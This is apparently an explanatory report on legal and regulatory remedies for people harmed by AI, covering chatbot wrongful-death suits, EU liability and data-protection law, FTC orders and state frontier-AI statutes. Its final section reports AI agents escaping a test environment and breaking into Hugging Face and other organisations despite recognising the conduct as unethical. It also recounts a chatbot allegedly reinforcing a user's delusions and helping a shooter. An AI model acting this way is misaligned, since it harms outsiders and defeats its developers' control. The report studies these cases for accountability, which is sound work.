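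This objection is strong against the argument that the car should have braked by itself, but weaker against the argument that Tesla should have limited where Autopilot could be used. General Motors already restricted its system to certain highways, federal crash investigators had recommended such limits in 2017, and Tesla's own expert accepted that the company could have imposed them. Tesla's best argument may be about causation, because one of the claimants' experts conceded that nobody could know whether McGee would have reached for his phone without Autopilot.

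The claimants also had trouble getting evidence. According to Electrek, Tesla told them that certain crash data did not exist, an independent researcher then recovered it, and Bloom penalised the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations.

### When a chatbot's user kills someone

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court that December. According to Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of Soelberg's delusions and built them into a world of conspiracies and attempts to kill him.

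Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, separately from the state case over the death of his mother, Adams. Both cases include claims for negligence and strict liability. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the federal case for the state one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI may be able to blame Soelberg for his own death. In the state case, it cannot blame Adams, but it can still argue that her son's crime, rather than its software, was the legal cause of her death.

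The strict liability claims also depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" in a group of twelve California cases over psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated another company's chatbot app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. If a court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, the claimants can still claim negligence. OpenAI may also argue that Section 230 protects it, although ChatGPT writes its own replies.

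The claims after a mass shooting in Canada rely more on what OpenAI's staff knew. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and six people at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account months earlier, but she opened another. The company has said it considered alerting police but decided against it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

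By September there were 37 claims against OpenAI (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia also sued the company over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The victims had filed their lawsuits in California, but OpenAI argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for these deaths or for Adams's.

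### Is there a duty to warn?

US law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969, a student killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his university psychologist that he intended to. The psychologist had alerted campus police, who briefly detained the student, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. In 1976, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

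OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Its position does differ from a therapist's. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge danger, and Tarasoff was an identifiable target. A chatbot company has an enormous number of users, many of whom write about violence for innocent reasons.

Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a year for violent conversations, and ten of those users later attack someone. Reporting everyone would mean 9,990 false alarms, some of which could send armed police to the homes of people who were only writing fiction. If staff reviewed the conversations and reported only the 100 most alarming users, they might identify five of the ten attackers and raise 95 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a duty to report could be reasonable if it covered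 only threats that staff had examined and found credible.

The victims can also argue that they don't need the Tarasoff exception. A company has an ordinary duty not to make a crime more likely through its own conduct, so the case may depend on what ChatGPT told the shooter. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. The victims' lawyers will look for the requests it did answer. A judge has rejected the company's request to keep all the conversations sealed, Bot Mutiny reports, so outsiders will be able to compare the two accounts.

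These claimants have a stronger argument that the harm was foreseeable than the families who sued over the Buffalo supermarket shooting did, because OpenAI's staff had singled out this user. But a company can know that a user is dangerous without knowing whom she will attack. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, thinks companies should not be left to regulate themselves on this. If a law required companies to report certain threats, they and their users would at least know in advance when police would hear about a conversation.

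A potential victim who knows about the danger can sue before an attack happens. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. She says the company once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but failed to warn the people named in his chats (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*). OpenAI suspended the account the day before she sued. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a further hearing in May and to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). The order burdened OpenAI very little, which probably made it easier to get.

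### California bars one excuse

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. For example, a company whose AI agent deletes a stranger's records can't escape liability by saying that the agent acted on its own.

The claimant still has to prove a duty, carelessness and causation in a negligence case, or a defect in a product case. The section also lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was partly at fault. A developer could therefore no longer say "the AI did it by itself", but could say that no reasonable company would have foreseen what it did. Those arguments overlap, so judges will have to decide which one a developer is making.

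The forbidden defence also may not have worked often. Courts already hold companies responsible for machines that act without instructions, such as the Rambler with the loose drive shaft. The section is probably most useful for stopping a developer and an operator from both blaming the software, but it does not decide how much each should pay.

### Europe's new product law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older ones. Any individual who suffers a covered injury can claim, so a pedestrian has the same rights as a car's owner. Bystanders could already claim under the old directive. For people harmed by automated systems, the main changes are that software, including AI and programs that run online, now clearly counts as a product, and that claimants get more help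 with evidence.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update, or for failing to supply a necessary security update. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable.

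The directive lets people, but not companies, claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. If a fake nude makes a woman clinically depressed, she might have a claim if she can show that the image generator was defective. Lost income counts if it results from a covered injury. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not count by themselves, so the directive would not help someone refused a loan because of faulty software.

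The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but she can get help at each stage:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
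- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, but they are still valuable because they make it riskier for a company to withhold evidence. CK, the Austrian woman whom a phone company turned down, won a ruling in 2019 but was still seeking an explanation years later, partly because the company that withheld it faced few consequences.

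A company can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though countries may restrict this defence. The defence could become common in cases about AI models, because even their developers often can't predict how they will behave. Courts should be wary of accepting it from a company that released a model it knew was unpredictable.

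Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party was also to blame. On the jury's findings in *Benavides*, Tesla would therefore have owed the full $129 million in compensation, though it could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the system did. It could have helped people with discrimination claims, which the product directive doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it that October. People who can't use the product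 directive therefore depend on each country's negligence rules.

### Should a careful developer pay?

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that US courts should treat training and releasing the most advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they had taken reasonable care. A claimant who sues for negligence has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer skipped. But nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could follow the industry's best practice and still endanger many people. Courts also rarely ask whether a careful company should have released the system at all. A developer that has to pay even when it was careful has a reason to ask that question itself, and to look for precautions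 that no judge would know to require.

Ordinary damages cannot give developers enough reason to prevent the worst disasters, because no company could pay them. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected cost to society is $100 million. But if the developer has only $50 billion, its own expected cost is $5 million, and a purely self-interested company would spend no more than that on prevention. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, even if nobody acted maliciously. If the developer expected to lose ten such cases, an extra $9.5 million in each would cover the $95 million difference. He also recommends compulsory insurance.

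US precedent is a serious obstacle to the second part of this plan. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of at least ten times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use them to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's extra damages could be far larger than the compensation in a minor case, and they would be for a disaster that has not harmed anyone yet.

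The first part is also open to doubt. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. More than a billion people use AI, so a developer can argue that it is in common use. Weil's side could reply that using a chatbot is common but training a frontier model is not, just as many people use petrol but few run refineries.

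Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage useful systems, since a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. This concern is reasonable for work such as medical research, but a government can subsidise research without making injured strangers bear the cost. A better objection concerns systems that replace something more dangerous. If a driverless taxi company paid for every injury while human drivers paid only for careless ones, the rule could favour human drivers. This disadvantage disappears if the machine is safe enough. Suppose, as an invented example, that human drivers injure 100 pedestrians and are at fault in 60 cases. A driverless fleet that injured 20 over the same distance and compensated all of them would still pay for fewer injuries than the human drivers.

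The case for strict liability seems strongest when an AI system itself causes physical harm to someone who had no part in using it. It is weaker when a user deliberately misuses a general-purpose tool, because the developer may have little control over that person. Under strict liability, claimants would still have to prove causation, which is likely to be the hardest question in the chatbot cases.

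### Losses that nobody pays for

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled against businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers during a four-month gas leak. The leak had not damaged their property, and the court saw no clear way to decide which businesses in the region could claim. A café that loses customers because a broken-down driverless fleet blocks its street would probably lose a negligence claim for the same reason. A jobseeker rejected by badly tested software might also lose, unless discrimination law or another statute covers her.

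There are exceptions. Britain's highest court held in 1994 that an employer who writes a careless reference can be liable to a former employee who misses out on a job because of it. A person with a false automated score could argue that her case is similar, but the company that scored her may never have dealt with her, so she would be asking a court to extend the rule.

Some losses are too small for one person to sue over. Axios describes an Australian case in which a man's AI agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full class, pushing somebody else out. Nobody would hire a lawyer over one missed class. If agents cost 500,000 people $20 each this way, the losses would total $10 million, but no victim would have a reason to sue alone. A class action can combine the claims, but only if lawyers can find the victims and show that the same conduct harmed them all.

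Some defendants cannot pay, and others, such as government agencies with immunity, do not have to. A start-up that deploys a powerful model may have too few assets to pay a court judgment. Claimants then look for a richer defendant, usually the developer, but they must prove a separate case against it.

Laws usually require insurance to cover the harm, although the minimum may be too low. California has required driverless car companies to have at least $5 million in cover, less than Cruise reportedly paid one woman. The UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 set up a more generous scheme. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A pedestrian does not have to prove a defect or find out which company wrote the software. The scheme covers only cars that the government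 recognises as self-driving, and the government planned to start its full approval system for these cars in 2027.

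## What can regulators and public campaigns stop?

Someone who cannot afford a lawsuit can still complain to a regulator, usually for free. Regulators can demand internal records and sometimes halt a system for everybody, but they decide how seriously to pursue each complaint.

### What happens to a complaint in Europe

In March 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint about ChatGPT with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked the chatbot who he was, and it had falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also included true details, such as his home town.

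Article 77 of the GDPR, which Norway also applies, lets people complain to a data protection authority if they think an organisation is using their personal data unlawfully, even if they are not its customers. They can choose the authority where they live, work or where the breach happened. If the company has its main European office in another country, that country's authority normally leads the investigation, as Ireland's does for OpenAI.

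The authority can fine the company or order it to correct or delete the data. Under Article 58(2)(f), it can also restrict or ban the processing, which may effectively halt the system.

Article 78 lets complainants take the authority to court if they hear nothing for three months or disagree with its decision. In December 2023, in cases involving the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that judges must review these decisions in full. But in September 2024 it ruled that an authority does not always have to act on a breach. In that case, an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data without permission, and the bank had already disciplined her. The court accepted that the authority might not need to do more. Complainants can therefore insist on a proper investigation and a reasoned answer, but usually not on a ban.

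An authority can also satisfy the three-month rule simply by writing that it is still investigating. From April 2027, new EU rules will set deadlines for cross-border cases, normally 12 to 15 months. In the United Kingdom, the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the regulator need not reach a firm conclusion on every complaint.

The EU's AI Act has a separate complaints procedure. Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces, lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, a body that checks product safety. Steptoe notes that complainants need not show a specific interest. A campaign group can therefore complain, as can a company whose network an AI agent has broken into, even if nobody misused personal data.

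Under Article 79, the authority evaluates a system that threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it, generally within 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. The ban or restriction can extend across the EU if neither another government nor the European Commission objects within a set period.

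| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | A person whose data the organisation uses | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach |
| What the authority must do | Investigate as far as appropriate, and report progress or the outcome within three months | Take the complaint into account in its checks |
| What it can halt | The use of personal data | The supply or use of the system |
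| If it does nothing | The complainant can take it to court | The Act provides no remedy, though national law may |

The AI Act lets more people complain than the GDPR does, but entitles them to less afterwards. *Recital 170*, part of the Act's introduction, justifies this by stating that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. That justification is weak for people who can't use the GDPR. Most duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits also do not apply until December 2027, so until then complaints about these systems will mostly have to rely on the Act's short list of banned practices.

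### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The best-known halt began when Italy's data protection authority opened an urgent investigation without waiting for a complaint, after heavy press coverage of ChatGPT and a leak of users' data (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, had not informed the people concerned, produced inaccurate information about them and did not check children's ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

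Less than two weeks later, the authority (the Garante) set conditions for lifting the order. According to its notice *ChatGPT*, several of them protected people who had never used the chatbot. OpenAI had to explain how it used their data and give them an easy way to object. It also had to let them correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible.

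The authority lifted the order on 28 April, after 29 days. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI had made more information available to users and non-users. But the company said it could not yet correct false statements, so it offered only erasure.

The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court held that Italy should have handed the file to the Irish regulator, because Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Dublin office as its EU base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and the Irish regulator can now take up the allegations.

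The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch. It still credits the temporary order with real changes, including a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training. That credit seems fair. The halt worked quickly because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, but the annulment left no final decision for people elsewhere to cite.

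### The Irish case against X

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had to ask a judge to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X had refused to stop or to delay the next version, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). On 8 August 2024, the regulator sought an urgent High Court order suspending the processing, using a power that it said it had not used before (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The judge agreed that the matter was urgent, noting that X had introduced some safeguards only months after it started using the posts.

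X gave a temporary undertaking that day and made it permanent on 4 September, so the court never ruled on whether the training was lawful. The Irish Times reported that X agreed to delete and not use posts collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August 2024, a period of about twelve weeks. X did not promise to stop collecting later posts or to delete any model it had already trained.

According to heise online's *Suspected GDPR violations*, noyb considered the outcome inadequate and complained in nine EU countries, accusing the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, of being unwilling to enforce the law fully. In April 2025, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into training Grok on public posts, which it had challenged in court eight months earlier. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened another inquiry into Grok's sexualised images of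 people who had not consented.

The same regulator got a longer pause from Meta without going to court. In June 2024, Meta agreed to postpone training its AI models on Europeans' public posts. It began the training in May 2025, after making it easier for people to object and adding technical safeguards, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports. The negotiations may have helped Meta too, because the judges who later ruled for it in Cologne counted people's ability to object in its favour.

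### Companies that stay away

These halts depended on the companies having European offices or customers to lose. In January 2025, Italy ordered the Chinese company behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026. It had by then lasted far longer than the ban on ChatGPT, mainly because DeepSeek did not negotiate.

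That October, Italy also ordered a company in the British Virgin Islands to stop processing Italian users' data through Clothoff, an app that makes fake nudes. Such apps harm people who never use them. But an Italian regulator has little power over a small offshore company, which can rename its app.

Clearview AI, an American company, has collected billions of photographs from the internet, mostly of people who have never heard of the company, for a face recognition database. Authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it and ordered it to stop, but it has largely ignored them. It did stop offering its service in Canada in 2020 while privacy commissioners there were investigating it.

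Governments can also make internet providers block a service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 because it generated sexual images. Both restored access within about a month, after X promised better safeguards.

### How the FTC banned two products

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. In December 2023 it settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the company had not told shoppers about the technology and had discouraged staff from doing so.

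Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. It once flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. Staff followed innocent people around, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police, sometimes in front of their families. False matches were more likely in stores in areas where black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it.

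The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same. If Rite Aid used another biometric system, it would have to notify people when it acted against them because of a match, and answer their complaints in writing.

Very few shoppers could have won all this alone, because they did not know that a camera had misidentified them. But Rite Aid had stopped using the technology in 2020, more than three years before the settlement, so the ban prevented future use rather than ending a current harm. The settlement did not compensate the people whom staff had wrongly accused. The company then failed and closed its last stores in October 2025, less than two years after the settlement (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores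 after 63 years in business*).

The FTC's order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools, ended for political reasons. The agency alleged that one of Rytr's tools could write unlimited detailed product reviews with invented facts, which would mislead shoppers who had never used the tool. In December 2024, the FTC banned Rytr from selling any such service for 20 years.

A year later, under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC cancelled the order. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The agency's stated legal reason was that a tool is not unlawful merely because someone might use it for fraud. Ferguson had made a similar argument when he voted against the original order, according to Inside Privacy. His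 objection is serious, since the FTC had not alleged that Rytr knew of any deceptive use. But the shoppers the order was meant to protect had no right to defend it.

| Halt | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 29 days | OpenAI accepted the regulator's conditions |
| Meta's AI training on EU posts, 2024 | About 11 months | Meta changed its plans |
| X's use of some posts for Grok, 2024 | Permanent, for about twelve weeks of posts | Nothing; later posts were never covered |
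| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 | Nothing by then |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | A few weeks or less | X promised safeguards |
| Rite Aid's face recognition, 2023 | Five years planned | The company closed after about two |
| Rytr's review tool, 2024 | 20 years planned | The FTC cancelled the order after one |

Several of these halts were quicker than the court cases over benefits. No victim had to show standing, and the regulators could obtain evidence that an outsider would have had to sue for. Regulators are particularly well suited to dealing with harm scattered across many people, because they can act on a pattern that no individual can see.

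A regulator with thousands of complaints has to choose which to pursue, and it may be right to put one dangerous system ahead of many trivial mistakes. But noyb calculated that only about 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 led to a fine. This suggests that a company can often expect to escape a fine, though it doesn't measure how often authorities wrongly do nothing, because many complaints are weak or end in a voluntary correction.

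Under the GDPR, a court can review an authority's failure to act, but Americans generally cannot force the FTC to bring a case, nor can they sue a company under the FTC Act themselves. A bystander with a good claim of her own should therefore not let its deadline pass while she waits for a regulator.

### Florida sues OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue companies on the public's behalf. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including deceptive marketing, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

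Much of it concerns ChatGPT's users, especially children, but it also describes people whom users killed. In 2025 a student, Phoenix Ikner, killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The state alleges that ChatGPT discussed with him what makes a shooting national news, told him when the student union was busy, and explained how to operate his handgun minutes before he used it.

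In its lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, Florida seeks damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful breach of its consumer law. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state also asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent. It does not ask the court to shut ChatGPT down altogether.

The nuisance claim is the most useful one for bystanders because it could support an order to reduce the danger to everyone. As a state, Florida also does not have to identify the next victim, so it avoids the problem that defeated Adolph Lyons, who could not show that the police would choke him again.

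The claim could still fail. OpenAI can argue that the gunman, not the chatbot, caused the deaths. Some courts also refuse to extend nuisance law to products. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a manufacturer doesn't control how people use a product after selling it. But OpenAI keeps control of ChatGPT, which runs on its servers, so it may find this argument harder to make.

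The victims' families do not control Florida's case, and the state could settle for warnings and penalties paid into its own treasury. The widow of one of the men killed has filed her own lawsuit in federal court.

### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Three states have passed laws aimed at developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve deception that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

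California's definition is somewhat wider, as it also includes a developer losing control of a model in a way that kills or injures even one person, and model theft that leads to a death or injury. But the shooting at Florida State University would probably not count, because it had eight casualties and the developer had not lost control of the model. A false arrest or a fake nude falls far outside the definition.

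California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Members of the public can also report incidents to California's emergency services office. But California exempts these reports from its public records law, so a victim cannot use that law to obtain the developer's account of what happened.

A harmed bystander cannot sue under the California or New York law, because only the attorney general can seek penalties from developers. The Illinois law appears to work the same way. She can still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and the safety plans that these laws require developers to publish could help her show that a company ignored its own precautions.

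None of the three laws lets officials switch off a model simply because it is dangerous. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. High reporting thresholds exclude near misses that could reveal a serious fault, though they also spare regulators thousands of trivial reports. Several states are now using consumer protection laws to investigate hacking by AI agents.

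Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress that would let the federal government block dangerous models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would go furthest before release, requiring developers of advanced models to get approval first. Only the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, appears to offer outsiders much direct help. It would make developers liable when a model harms third parties in ways nobody intended. Depending on the final wording, a bystander might not have to identify a careless mistake. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

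### Why governments cancel systems

Agencies also abandon systems without being ordered to. For *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) looked for automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 systems, more than half in policing and justice. They then studied 12 in detail and interviewed 23 people.

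| Factor behind the decision | Cases out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |

These factors overlap, with an average of more than two per case. The legal category also includes nine decisions by city councils to ban face recognition or predictive policing, so only about ten cases involved lawsuits or formal complaints. Redden and colleagues note that civil society groups had campaigned for years before the councils acted.

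Agencies dropped 31 of the systems when they were already in use, 18 of them after a government review or legal challenge. Only 12 ended during development or a trial, when stopping is cheaper and fewer people have been harmed. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, almost all on face recognition.

The study can't show how often campaigns succeed, because it did not count systems that stayed in use despite protests. It probably missed many that agencies dropped quietly, since the researchers relied on experts and public documents. For campaigners, the list still suggests that evidence a system does not work may persuade an agency that is unmoved by arguments about rights. The two kinds of objection often appear together.

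Bans can also be temporary. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In 2022, after a rise in murders, the city allowed police to use it again to investigate violent crimes.

### Two campaigns over licence-plate cameras

Police in thousands of American communities use cameras made by Flock Safety, which photograph passing cars and store their number plates in a searchable database. Drivers cannot opt out, and few could show the kind of injury a federal court requires.

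Austin, Texas, had been trying out the cameras under a contract due to expire at the end of June 2025. Local groups argued that immigration officials could use the data, and that other states' police could use it to track women seeking abortions. A city audit had also found that officers had not properly documented about a fifth of their searches. In early June, the city manager withdrew a proposal to extend the programme before the council could vote on it, and the contract lapsed.

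Supporters of the cameras had a reasonable case, because the cameras help police find stolen cars and suspects. Crime victims who might have benefited were probably less organised than the opponents. The council could have kept the cameras but limited how long police stored the data and who could search it. But the audit gave residents some reason to doubt that officers would follow such rules.

The campaign only had to persuade the city not to renew its contract, which is often easier than persuading it to break one. It did not have to prove that the cameras were illegal or had harmed anyone. The city's decision did not affect cameras that private businesses and homeowners' associations had bought.

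Cancelling a contract can be harder than letting it lapse. In August 2025, Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract with Flock early after a state audit found that the company had given federal border officials access to data from Illinois cameras. Flock took the cameras down, then put them back up without the city's permission. Evanston sent the company a legal demand to remove them and covered them with black plastic in the meantime.

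## Can outsiders halt AI agents or the building of new models?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed that their models also broke into outside organisations during tests.

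OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Those employees may never find out, because these details alone don't trigger California's breach notification law, which applies to information such as social security numbers and medical information.

The organisations whose systems the agents entered may want compensation and better containment. Some campaign groups have gone further and asked a court to stop the leading companies from building new models.

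### Is it hacking if nobody told the agent to do it?

The main US hacking law, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue for compensation and an injunction, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating a break-in can easily reach that amount. They must sue within two years of the break-in or of discovering the damage.

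The hard part is proving intent. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) notes that no human at these companies told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current law for charges. The Act also punishes reckless damage to a computer, but only if the person meant to access it without permission.

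The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like a confession. The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it skips the legal difficulty. US courts often hold a company responsible for what employees do in the course of their work. An agent is legally a tool, so a court would have to extend that rule to software. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". That would be damning if an agent's knowledge counted as the company's. But Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official quoted in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), thinks an agent's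 intentions will be hard to attribute to its developer.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, argues that only the first company to suffer such an escape could say it did not know its agents might do this. After several incidents, a company that runs the same tests knows what to expect. If one test run in 1,000 ends in a break-in, a company that carries out 10,000 runs can expect about ten break-ins, even though it wants none of them and cannot say who the victims will be. That looks like recklessness at least. But courts have seldom treated such statistical certainty as knowledge, since a builder who puts up enough towers can also expect some workers to die.

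The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, so a victim who argues only that OpenAI built its agents carelessly may lose.

A criminal case seems unlikely for now. FBI Director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche has said only that his department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

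### California's hacking law, negligence and a private deal

Section 502 of California's Penal Code is somewhat better for victims. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer "or causes to be accessed" one, which more naturally fits a company that sends out agents. The owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue for compensation, including the cost of checking whether anything was altered. Victims have three years to sue and don't need to meet a $5,000 minimum, and the judge can award legal fees. The victim must still prove that the company acted knowingly.

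Negligence does not require knowledge or intent. Jack Nelson, the deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to someone who keeps a tiger and does not lock the cage. In most US states, though, the owner of a wild animal has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked, whereas someone harmed by software has to show what precaution the developers failed to take. The victim may also struggle to recover purely financial losses, as the businesses near the Californian gas leak did. A claim for corrupted data or disabled machines would be stronger than one for staff time.

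| Option | Who can use it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
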